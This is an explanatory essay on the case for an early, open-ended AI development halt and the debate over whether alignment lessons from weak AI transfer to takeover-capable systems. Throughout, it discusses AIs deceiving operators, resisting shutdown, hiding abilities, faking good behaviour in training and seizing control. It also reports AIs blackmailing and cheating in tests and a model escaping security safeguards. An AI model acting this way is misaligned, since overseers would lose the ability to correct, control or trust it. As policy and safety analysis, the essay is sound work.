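# Why Some Want an Early AI Halt With No End Date: The Argument That Lessons From Weak AI Do Not Carry Over

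## What is the argument, and what does it recommend?

An AI pause, or halt, is a stop to building AI systems more capable than the strongest existing ones, known in the field as the frontier. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop for six months. Thousands of people signed, though few wanted exactly that. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the organisers of a debate on pausing later that year could not find anyone to argue for the six-month version. Most people thought the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so the pause would leave the world more or less where it had been. A serious proposal therefore has to specify when the pause begins and what ends it, and people who favour a pause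 disagree about both.

Many supporters of a pause would wait. In *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace (2026) lists the reasons she hears most often. Pausing at the last possible moment would give researchers the most advanced AI possible to help with safety work. The world may be willing to pause for only a few months, and should not use those months early. If a pause came and AI then did not look very dangerous, the public might turn against safety measures in general. On this view, current models are also not dangerous yet.

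Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to any significant degree. Working on their alignment risks felt to him like running experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Even now, he wants "pacing" rather than a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe.

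Others want to stop at once. Grace does mostly for practical reasons, because stopping takes a while and a world that has managed it once will find it easier to do again. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then reach an international deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), that deal is either Plan A (a coordinated slow climb to superintelligence) or Plan S (a full shutdown of frontier development). Neither Grace's reasons nor Lifland's depend on the belief that little can be learned from today's models.

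A third case for stopping now depends on rejecting Amodei's gold mine argument. Its supporters think that little of what researchers learn by making today's systems behave well will apply to systems able to overpower humanity. If they are right, there is little to gain by waiting. The best-known proponent of this view is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and one of the first people to work on the problem, co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares is its president. Together they wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI spent most of its existence on mathematical research into how to make a powerful AI safe, but has since changed course. In 2025 it told supporters that their donations used to pay for papers on alignment, and had more recently paid for a technical governance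 team and the book.

### Training, alignment and transfer

Engineers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a neural network, a program containing a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, and run an automatic procedure that repeatedly nudges those numbers towards whatever scores better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the two main stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns from text, and developers can measure how well it has learned to compress the information in that text. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for doing things they want, such as solving science problems, writing code, or being a helpful and honest assistant.

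MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an online statement of its case, describes AIs made this way as "grown". Developers understand the procedure but understand the resulting numbers much less well, and they cannot tell from those numbers why a system makes a given choice.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Those situations are where most of the difficulty lies. Developers can score a system's behavior during training and adjust the system until it scores well. But an AI may give all the answers they want on an ethics test without having the values that would lead a person to give them, a difference that may never matter in familiar situations.

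When something goes wrong, the industry iterates. Developers build a system, watch it fail, fix it and build a stronger one. For example, if a chatbot flatters its users, people notice and complain, the developers change how they reward it, and the next version flatters less. Much of engineering has advanced this way. The method works only if people notice the failures and survive to fix them.

With weak AI, the second condition is not in doubt. "Weak AI" here means any AI too weak to take control from humanity. (Philosophers also use the phrase for AI without a mind.) A program that outdoes every living mathematician is still weak AI if it could not take control. Takeover-capable AI is an AI, or a group of AIs, that would succeed in taking control if it tried. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every strategically important kind of thinking, which is a higher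 bar. A system, or a large number of copies of one, might become takeover-capable without being superintelligent, for instance by being very good at a few of those kinds of thinking.

Transfer is the degree to which an alignment method or finding that holds for weaker AI systems still holds for systems capable of takeover. Many everyday lessons transfer well. Someone who has learned in an empty car park how hard to brake and how far ahead to look can use nearly all of it on a motorway, because the brake pedal works the same way even though speeds are higher and mistakes are more dangerous.

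MIRI thinks that testing a superintelligence in a setting where it has no real option to take over would yield lessons that do not transfer to a setting where it does. It compares this to testing whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game, where they know you are watching. If they play fair, you have learned nothing, because a sensible would-be tyrant would play fair too. More games, or longer and more elaborate ones, would not help, because the player would still have no real chance to seize something worth having.

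### The six steps

The parts of the argument are scattered through MIRI's publications. In order, they run as follows.

1. As AI systems grow stronger, their abilities will come to extend further than their alignment does.
2. Nobody can safely test beforehand the conditions that matter, namely those in which an AI really could take control.
3. So work on weak AI, even near the frontier, teaches little about the decisive case.
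4. So waiting for stronger models adds danger and little knowledge.
5. So development should stop early.
6. The missing knowledge is theoretical and nobody can schedule its arrival, so the halt should have no end date.

A person could accept either of the first two steps without the other. Step 1 is that an AI's skills keep working in circumstances far from anything in training while its good behaviour does not. Soares calls the point where this happens the "sharp left turn". Step 2 is that even if an AI's alignment did extend as far as its abilities, its developers might have no safe way to confirm it. MIRI grants that a theory of intelligence might one day connect how a superintelligence acts in training with how it acts once it is free to do as it likes. But the real test of such a theory happens only once, when a much smarter AI has genuine opportunities to take over, and if the theory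 is wrong, nobody is left to revise it.

Step 3 combines the two and applies only to takeover-capable systems. Supporters of the argument can accept that research on current models makes those models better behaved and helps the people who rely on them. But MIRI argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence do not naturally appear while systems are still weak enough to be safe, so researchers get no practice at solving them. The step includes the words "even near the frontier" because the obvious reply is to study the strongest model available, and supporters think even that model is too weak to provide the necessary practice.

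Step 4 also depends on the drawbacks of waiting. Models grow more powerful in the meantime, and MIRI doubts that anyone could predict the point of no return well enough to stop just short of it. It also expects a shutdown to become harder to carry out as the economy comes to depend on AI. Someone who expected to learn a great deal from the next few generations of models might accept these drawbacks, but a person who has accepted step 3 expects to learn little and so has little reason to accept them.

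This leads to step 5, the early halt. Developers would stop building more capable AI as soon as governments can arrange it, rather than when systems are close to being takeover-capable.

Steps 1 to 5 don't settle how long the halt should last, so one could accept them and ask for ten years. Step 6 rules out a fixed term with a claim about what kind of knowledge is missing. If observing weak systems will not supply that knowledge, it has to come from theory-first research, which tries to understand minds and goals well enough to predict how a system will behave before anyone builds it. MIRI says that the field is nowhere near this and that the work could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". Nobody can predict when such a discovery will come, so the proposed halt is open-ended and would last until a stated condition is met.

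MIRI's proposed halt is open-ended but not necessarily permanent. Its loose condition for building superintelligence is that people should wait at least until there is a scientific consensus that they can do so without destroying themselves. According to the discussion of MIRI's 2024 mission and strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares both think that humanity should not attempt the technical problem at its current level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter.

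### What MIRI asked for in 2024

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction Risk from AI* (September 2024) states the conclusion most briefly, saying that human survival likely depends on delaying superintelligence "as soon as we can for as long as necessary". The first half of that phrase is step 5 and the second is step 6.

MIRI wants an early halt partly because of when it thinks superintelligence could arrive. In 2024 it was not comfortable ruling out superintelligence within a year or two, and would have been surprised if it were still several decades away. It also expected that a superintelligence with its own goals and no particular regard for people would use the planet in ways people could not survive. This would not require malice, just as builders need no malice towards the crabgrass on the site of a car park. In *The Problem*, a year later, MIRI reported that its research leadership put the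 probability of extinction above 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term.

Most of the briefing's second half argues against alternatives to a halt. MIRI considers "wait and see" probably not survivable, because a superintelligent adversary would hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. It expects attempts to restrain or deceive such a system to fail, and it calls plans to align a superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs unsound. It does not put its hopes in a well-funded crash programme either, because it doubts that the people in charge could tell a correct solution from one that would kill everybody. On this view, money and urgency would not reliably shorten the halt.

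The remaining option is an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what goes into making it. MIRI admits that this is "a large ask". It thinks national rules copied by a few close allies would not be enough, because a superintelligence would be equally deadly whoever built it.

MIRI did not expect governments to agree to a ban right away. In the near term, it wanted them to build what it called the "off-switch", the systems and procedures they would need to carry out a ban if they ever decided on one. Governments would start by identifying who is involved and tracking the relevant hardware, and would restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites. They would also decide in advance who gives the order to shut down and how others carry it out. MIRI hoped that people who did not want a ban might still support the off-switch,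 since it would also help with smaller accidents.

Nearly two years later, in July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

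As of December 2026, no general halt is in force. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, found that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Each company acted on its own, and common limits are still only a proposal.

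## Why might alignment fail to carry over when abilities grow?

The case for an early halt begins with the prediction that AI systems' abilities will eventually extend further than their alignment. The best-known argument for this is in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expected that some team would eventually build an AI able to master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. It would probably not need specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without first undergoing generations of selection for rocket engineering. He predicted that, at the same moment, the good behaviour its developers had relied on would turn out to be shallow.

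### How the sharp left turn is supposed to happen

Soares argues that training on very different tasks pushes AI systems towards a common way of thinking. To win a game, prove a theorem or repair a program, a system has to work out what is true and which actions will get results, and the same habits of thought help with all of these tasks. Soares calls this common way of thinking an "attractor well" because systems tend to end up there from many starting points, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. The sharp left turn is a system's shift into this way of thinking.

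This way of thinking is compatible with almost any goal. The skills used to plan famine relief would also help plan a bank robbery. Soares says that the well has a "free parameter", the system's goal, and that nothing of similar strength pulls this goal towards the one its developers want.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky explains why abilities might carry over when alignment does not. If a system has a false belief, its predictions go wrong and training corrects it. As he puts it, "reality hits back". But if a system's goal fits what its developers want in every case they test and departs from it elsewhere, the goal produces no failed predictions, so training has nothing to correct.

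A 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, makes the same point with two examples. In the first, a flaw in the training data gives a model the habit of expecting answers to logarithm problems to start with the digit 2. Later, the model uses a logarithm while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulation goes wrong. The model finds the error and recalculates without the habit. Its developers don't have to intervene, because the mistake interfered with the model's task.

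In the second example, training meant to make a model nice also leaves it with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. The model may well detect this desire in its own behaviour. But whether it does anything about it depends on what it already values, and it can't learn from a failed simulation that the desire was a mistake. It might drop the desire, drop the niceness, or blend the two into something new.

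Soares thinks growing ability actively damages alignment, rather than merely failing to help it. Developers might train a system to let people switch it off, but a system with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying on. As Yudkowsky puts it, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call the willingness to accept correction and shutdown "corrigibility", and Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that has it. He compares the task to taking a system that has learned arithmetic from many problems and training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might survive on familiar problems, but it conflicts with everything else the system has learned about arithmetic.

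Soares illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains AI systems in video games and simulations, and finds that they readily pursue goals described in plain English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as a rehearsal for shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, so that they learn to limit their side effects. It also asks them moral questions, such as whether to poison the operator's opponent, and they learn the right answers as easily as anything else. The team concludes that it got lucky and alignment was easy.

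Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had taught it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and Soares predicts that this lesson will carry over well, because accurate beliefs help with any goal. He predicts that the shutdown training will not carry over, so the system starts to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators where that is useful. Before the turn, the team had no reason to trust one lesson more than the other, since the system had passed the tests for both.

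Soares thinks the broad kind of intelligence that sets people apart from chimpanzees would be enough to make an AI dangerous. He says the turn could also happen through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly uses its new abilities to redesign itself, but his argument doesn't require it. Humans left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains.

### Is evolution good evidence?

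Soares and Yudkowsky both use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more copies of their genes, whether through their own children or through relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Selection produced people who got hungry and enjoyed sex, rather than people who cared about inclusive genetic fitness, and in the ancestral environment that was enough. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

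Yudkowsky adds that the link between human desires and reproduction broke late and fast. Farming did not break it. Much later, contraception and many other technologies arrived in one burst, and many of the conditions that had maintained the link failed at about the same time. He also stresses that evolution is the only known case of an outside process producing a general intelligence, so he is suspicious of people who give this example little weight.

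The most thorough criticism comes from the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He thinks human abilities took off for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. For most of the history of animal life, what each creature learned was lost when it died. Only genes passed to the next generation, and they changed very slowly. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting people pass on what they had learned.

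Pope estimates the effect with deliberately cautious numbers. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, it would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. So humans pulled ahead when they could pass on what they learned, which required no sudden improvement in individual brains.

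AI developers have no bottleneck of this kind to remove. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than training millions of short-lived models and throwing away what each one learned. Pope says that expecting AI to repeat the human leap is like a carmaker fearing that its cars will explode because a rival's did, when the rival had fitted landmines as hubcaps.

Pope also rejects the idea that human desires show what happens when a trained system meets a new environment. Modern people learn their tastes and values from scratch in the modern world, so they are a new training run rather than a system trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a modern city. The same learning process produced different results from different inputs, which is much less surprising than a finished system changing its behaviour.

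Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, add an objection about precision in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection can shape a brain only through the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train a neural network, directly adjusts every number in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison than natural selection. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very likely come to think so too.

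One unpersuaded reader replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum that although developers can change every number in the network, they do so through a simple scoring rule and a standard update method, both of which would easily fit into DNA. In the reader's view, being able to change every number is no great advantage if nobody knows what the numbers should be.

Pope's argument removes most of the reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities just because humans had one. He still thinks AI could improve very quickly, either because AIs do AI research or because they look for new data to learn from, but he expects alignment methods to keep working. He lists eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in AI, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance. Engineers might need to adjust a method for a new kind of network, but would not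 have to abandon it. He suggests testing this by picking pairs of methods and advances at random.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the advances on his list are better ways to train, such as using memory more efficiently or choosing a better balance of data and model size. OpenMind's methods would probably have kept working after those too. Soares is worried about what happens when a system becomes able to do very different things, which more efficient training need not involve. His point about feedback also doesn't depend on evolution. Without mentioning natural selection, one can still ask what would correct a wrong goal the way a failed simulation corrects a wrong logarithm.

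### The case that alignment generalises further

Beren Millidge makes the opposite prediction in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Developers often train one model to produce answers and another, called a reward model, to judge them. Millidge starts from a passing suggestion in a paper about training language models that the reward model usually handles unfamiliar cases better than the model producing the answers. If that is true in general, he argues, an AI's understanding of what people want should extend further than its ability to bring it about.

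Millidge's main reason is that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and far more people can criticise a film than make one. Young children know well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. AI seems to follow the same pattern. A reward model is often just a small addition to a much larger model, and it works without much training. Language models also learn about human values from ordinary text, because people constantly write about their values, and he thinks these models judge ethical situations about as well as people do.

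He adds that a judge can handle uncertainty safely by treating anything unfamiliar as bad. A system that has to act in the world can't always be so cautious, because it needs to explore to succeed.

One reason for optimism is that people can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. Most people have no idea how to make a plague, yet they are firmly against making one. If developers can give an AI preferences like theirs, those preferences will already cover many things that neither the people nor the AI can do yet.

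Millidge makes a good case that capable AIs will understand human values, but Soares had already allowed for this. He wrote that a language model could do as well on moral questions as on any others without this being much evidence about alignment. OpenMind's systems also answered their moral questions correctly. Soares pointed out that chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that this doesn't mean a cleverer chimpanzee would stop eating from hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes.

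Millidge acknowledges that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by habit. He also warns that if developers train a powerful model to please a much weaker judge, the model may find the judge's blind spots. His argument is stronger against the fear that AIs will misunderstand what people want than against the fear that they will understand it and do something else.

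### How close do an AI's aims have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts more of the pessimists' case than Pope or Millidge does. In a late 2025 essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, he grants that AIs may well end up with strange motives, and that if an AI reshaped the whole future in pursuit of slightly wrong goals, the result could be worthless to people. But he thinks developers only need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, not one that people would trust to reshape the future.

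Carlsmith thinks this target leaves more room for error, because it depends on how the AI judges actions and not on what future it would most like to see. An honest person, in his sense, refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing means she will tell five later, because she isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. Similarly, an AI could refuse to resist shutdown simply because resisting is the wrong kind of action.

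He then imagines an AI that values "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This AI doesn't have quite the value its developers wanted, but it could still be safe if schmonesty and honesty agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, two honest people might disagree about far-fetched examples, and that would not be a good reason to distrust either in ordinary life.

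Carlsmith objects that Yudkowsky and Soares show that an AI's motives won't generalise perfectly, then treat this as if it meant the AI would go catastrophically wrong where it matters. He uses image recognition as an example. Programs that recognise cats do it in ways that are not quite human, and people can craft pictures that fool the programs but would never fool a person. Even so, the programs correctly label plenty of photographs unlike those they trained on.

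He also points out an advantage that AI developers have over natural selection. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so selection could not have made them care about it directly. AIs learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, from human writing. This doesn't guarantee that they will care about honesty, but their motives can form around a concept they already have. This advantage is a partial answer to the problem Millidge leaves open.

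The comparison with cat pictures has a weakness, however, because an image program does not search for pictures that will fool it. A capable planner with a difficult goal searches through possible actions, and it may find exactly the cases where schmonesty permits something that honesty forbids. Carlsmith discusses a version of this problem that researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbour", in which an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to gain power without technically lying. A large enough prize will outweigh a rule against seizing power that is too weak, but an absolute rule may make the AI too cautious to be useful. Developers also cannot avoid the problem by building only AIs without long-term goals, because people will want AIs that can, for example, make them money over ten years.

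Carlsmith's partial answer is that an honest person uses honesty as a filter. She rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, so she relies less on the exact details of the concept than someone who tries to be as honest as possible. He also focuses mainly on AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make the next generation safe. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. His argument is therefore better support for the claim that alignment could hold for a while as abilities grow than for the claim that it would hold for superintelligence.

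### Who is watching while the AI learns?

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, tries to explain the disagreement in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He thinks each side is picturing a different kind of AI. He considers autonomous learning the important factor, which combines coming up with new ideas, picking out the good ones, and building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has taught them anything.

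AI can already select and accumulate good ideas where something outside it reliably separates them from bad ones. A chess program can learn by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. A program that writes proofs can use software that checks them. But no such software exists for moral philosophy, military strategy or running a business. Humans make progress there partly by using what Byrnes calls "discernment", a sense of whether an idea is coherent. He argues that Pope explains how humans pass ideas on but not how they select and accumulate them.

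In early 2025, Byrnes thought that publicly available AIs did not yet have the whole combination to any significant degree. AI has advanced a lot since then, but success in mathematics would not be enough to show that this has changed. Software can check a formal proof, so even a very impressive proof would not show whether AI can make the same kind of progress in fields where people have to rely on discernment.

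Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a story instead. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a brain that learns, a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and so on, and tests them in Africa until they behave as she wants. Then she leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, birth control and video games. Human brains are much the same, but people have filled the world with options she never tested them with.

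This version avoids much of Pope's criticism, because Ev chooses her design on purpose, as AI developers do. It is less clear how disappointed she should be. Byrnes describes replies by Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell, who point out that humans haven't gone extinct, still want children and might one day settle other planets. Byrnes thinks anyone can invent an Ev who would be pleased with this and another who would be horrified, but his own point is that she would be surprised.

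Ev also spent 100,000 years away, but AI developers don't have to leave an AI alone that long. If people check its work at nearly every step, they can tell it what they think of each new option as it comes up, and their preferences can keep pace with its abilities, much as Millidge and Pope expect. If the AI learns by itself for a long time, its original motives have to guide it through situations nobody foresaw, and Soares's worry becomes much more serious.

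Byrnes expects people to build AIs of the second kind. A company that wants an AI chief executive will need one that keeps working things out in new areas without waiting for approval. He makes a similar point about plans to have AIs take over alignment research. An AI that speeds up human researchers can leave the judgement to them, but one that replaces them has to learn autonomously. Developers would therefore need to make it safe before they could rely on it. Still, it seems to Byrnes that an AI's obedience over long periods of autonomous learning is "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

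If Byrnes is right, the two sides disagree both about how neural networks learn and about how much companies will supervise their AIs when supervision slows the AIs down. Companies and governments have some control over the amount of supervision.

### What would count against the sharp left turn?

The phrase "sharp left turn" covers several predictions, and some could be wrong while others are right. *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates three main ones. The first is that an AI's abilities will extend to many areas its training did not cover. The second is that alignment methods that used to work will fail as this happens. The third is that people will be unable to step in, either because they don't notice in time or because they notice but can't find a solution.

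An AI could become broadly capable and still accept shutdown, in which case only the prediction that alignment methods will fail would be false. Or those methods could fail, and the developers could catch the problem and go back to an earlier version. Krakovna and colleagues treat as optional the further claims that abilities in different areas will improve together and that they will do so in a sudden jump. In one mechanism they describe, an AI's memory grows, and its alignment methods seem to work until its knowledge reaches a critical point, then fail. This can happen even if its developers don't change how they train it.

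Today's AIs often perform well in new fields, which supports the claim about abilities but is little evidence about whether alignment will fail. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later review of Soares's post, argues that many readers miss this distinction. They take him to be reporting a trend in which abilities have generalised better than alignment, when he is describing a mechanism that could break alignment later.

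This raises the suspicion that no evidence could count against Soares's view. He raises this objection in a footnote. He says he is naming in advance some things he would not count as evidence against his view, such as AIs answering moral questions well. He admits that his position has the "inconvenient property" that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the warning signs he expected had already appeared.

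He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He could not say what those levels were, but hoped to recognize them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that had never taken the turn would convince him he was wrong, but by then the question would no longer be urgent.

The vagueness about levels is a weakness. AI has passed many milestones since 2022, but Soares did not commit to any of them beforehand, so nobody can say whether he should have changed his mind.

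Barnett and colleagues press the complaint much harder, arguing that a theory of how AIs learn is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about superintelligence. They add that millions of people use AIs every day in situations the AIs' training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can learn little from friendly behaviour in a system that its developers trained to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could raise the same doubt about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without some specific reason to think so.

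Barnett and his colleagues also reject the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. The book's online supplement lists cases in which AIs blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users or praised Hitler, and presents them as signs of alien motives. The critics reply that humans do all of these things. Carlsmith makes the milder objection that anyone who treats the unstable behaviour of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot as evidence that alignment is hard should also count it as evidence the other way when later AIs behave well in unfamiliar situations.

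The cookie example is less convincing than it sounds, because people trust the coworker based on long experience with coworkers, who rarely poison one another. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that could take over if they tried. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum made the related point that an argument can be a good reason for concern before there is anything to observe. If a person can already describe how a model might fake good behaviour during training, that is a reason to worry that a much more capable model could do it.

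If Soares expects AIs to behave well before the sharp left turn, and his critics expect them to behave well throughout, then the good behaviour of today's chatbots also fits both views, so it neither refutes Soares nor supports him. That makes it hard to see how anyone could be highly confident in the sharp left turn from the argument alone, yet MIRI's leaders are highly confident of disaster.

Better tests are possible, because the mechanism should also affect AIs that are still weak. If Soares is right, then as models get better at pursuing long and difficult goals, they should lose habits that get in the way of those goals sooner than habits that help. Researchers could train a model to accept shutdown, let it learn for a long period with little supervision, and see whether it still accepts shutdown when doing so would mean failing its task. Carlsmith wants many experiments of this general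 kind, in which researchers train an AI on one set of choices and test it on others.

If such habits held up as models became more capable and learned more independently, that would be much stronger evidence against Soares's view than any number of correct answers to moral questions. But the evidence would still come from the period Yudkowsky and Soares call Before, when a misaligned AI could not kill everyone, and they would doubt that it applied to the period they call After.

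## Does the argument need a sudden jump in ability?

Yudkowsky and Soares now rely mainly on a version of the argument that does not need a sudden jump. The sharp left turn sounds like a single event, and many critics reply that no such event is coming. If AI systems improve a little at a time, these critics argue, each one will be much like the one before, and developers can carry their lessons forward from model to model. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, though, AI at some point goes from being unable to take over to being able to, whether its abilities rise in a leap or along a smooth curve, and nobody can run a safe test beyond that point.

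### Bob and the mock dictatorship

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after an AI or a group of AIs could kill everyone if it preferred to. People can see an AI fail and fix it Before, but a serious failure After would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers therefore have to do their alignment work Before, and it has to hold After, in conditions where they have never been able to test it.

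In their example, you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country. To test him, you first make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses his power. If Bob behaves well for a year, you learn little, as with the would-be tyrant playing a board game, because the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up or deny him the real job.

The town also doesn't give Bob the options that make a dictatorship dangerous. As dictator of the country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament and control the next election, whereas in the town he could perhaps give a friend the contract for collecting rubbish. So even if Bob isn't pretending, he has never had to decide whether to abuse that kind of power, and he may not know himself what he would do.

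An obvious response is to build a simulation in which an AI has, as far as it can tell, a real chance to seize power, and then train it to turn the chance down. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled, and the AI that matters will be harder to fool. They also think that being told you have a weapon is different from building one yourself and understanding in detail how it works. On their view, if an AI turns down a fake weapon, its developers learn only how an AI that can be fooled responds to being told it has one.

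If researchers had a good enough theory of how an AI thinks, they might be able to put it in nearly the same state of mind in the laboratory as it would be in if it really could take over. But they could fully test the theory only by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over.

The mind that researchers study Before may also be quite different from the one After. An AI could change a great deal as it develops into a superintelligence, or it could build successors that work differently inside. Applying the earlier lessons to the later minds therefore requires a theory of how minds change, and nobody has tested that theory either. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to having several superintelligences police one another. People could rehearse the arrangement with weak AIs, but its first full trial would be with AIs that could kill everyone if it failed.

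Some supporters of an early halt use a story about physics to show how a large body of evidence can mislead. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery at close to the speed of light, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's mechanics would have felt ready after a huge number of successful predictions. They would have failed, because Newton's laws break down at such speeds. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as a slight unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A regulator who refused permission because of Mercury would have been right, even though the decision would have seemed absurdly strict.

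The story depends heavily on which journey it uses. Newton's laws were accurate enough to send people to the Moon and probes to the outer planets, and those trips were also well beyond anything Newton could test. Whether old lessons fail in new conditions depends on how much the conditions differ in the ways that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the difference between Before and After is more like a trip at near light speed than a trip to the Moon, but the story does not show this.

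### Barak's reply: many Bobs and many failures

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares divide a continuous process into two stages. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* and the discussion beneath it, Barak (2025) argues that AI's skills improve steadily but unevenly, so different skills will pass the human level at different times. An AI might match a top expert of 2025 at hacking, later a top team, and later still the strongest government. He expects a noticeable gap between each level and the next.

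Barak also finds "takeover" too vague to serve as a dividing line. He is unsure whether an AI would have to control the United States, or whether controlling North Korea or a growing company would count. He expects people to gradually give AI control of important systems while also using AI to defend themselves and to study how to control it.

Barak thinks the Bob example leaves out most of Bob's career. In reality there would be many Bobs. The early ones would do short coding tasks, and later ones would do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager of other Bobs. One of them might become the real mayor of a town and then run a province, long before anybody considered putting a Bob in charge of a country. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last day, never slipping up in hiding its intentions while still failing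 at plenty of other tasks. Barak doesn't call this impossible, but he thinks it's highly unlikely.

He describes the models as a sequence, M₁, M₂, M₃, …, each more capable than the last. Developers use what they have learned from all the models up to Mₙ to align Mₙ₊₁, and then learn from Mₙ₊₁ too, so they never have to jump from M₁ to superintelligence. He does not believe that an alignment method will work one day and fail completely after the next training run. Some methods may get worse as models grow, but researchers can measure the decline as it happens.

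If models do develop a tendency to pursue their own goals in secret, Barak expects it to change gradually, if at all, from one model to the next. If researchers miss it in the laboratory, it should show up in the world as accidents and harms of increasing size. To stay hidden, a model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and be content to wait for one of them to act. An AI that already controlled a decent-sized company would have to pass up every chance to use the company for its own ends. There will also be many copies of models from several companies, and if enough of them consider trying something, people will catch some.

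Barak sees one process that could produce a real break, in which each model trains its successor without human help. Even then, if the first round took eight months and each later round took half as long as the one before, the whole series would take 16 months. In 2025 he did not think AI was heading that way, partly because large gains in efficiency would require new chips and data centres.

Barak admits that superintelligence might come from a completely different approach, which would make lessons from current models less useful. But he thinks it would then take longer to arrive, and current development would be less risky. Another commenter replies that both approaches may be possible at once, and that a breakthrough could come at any time. Barak thinks that on this view no evidence could change the commenter's mind, since anyone can imagine an unknown breakthrough that makes every existing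 alignment method useless.

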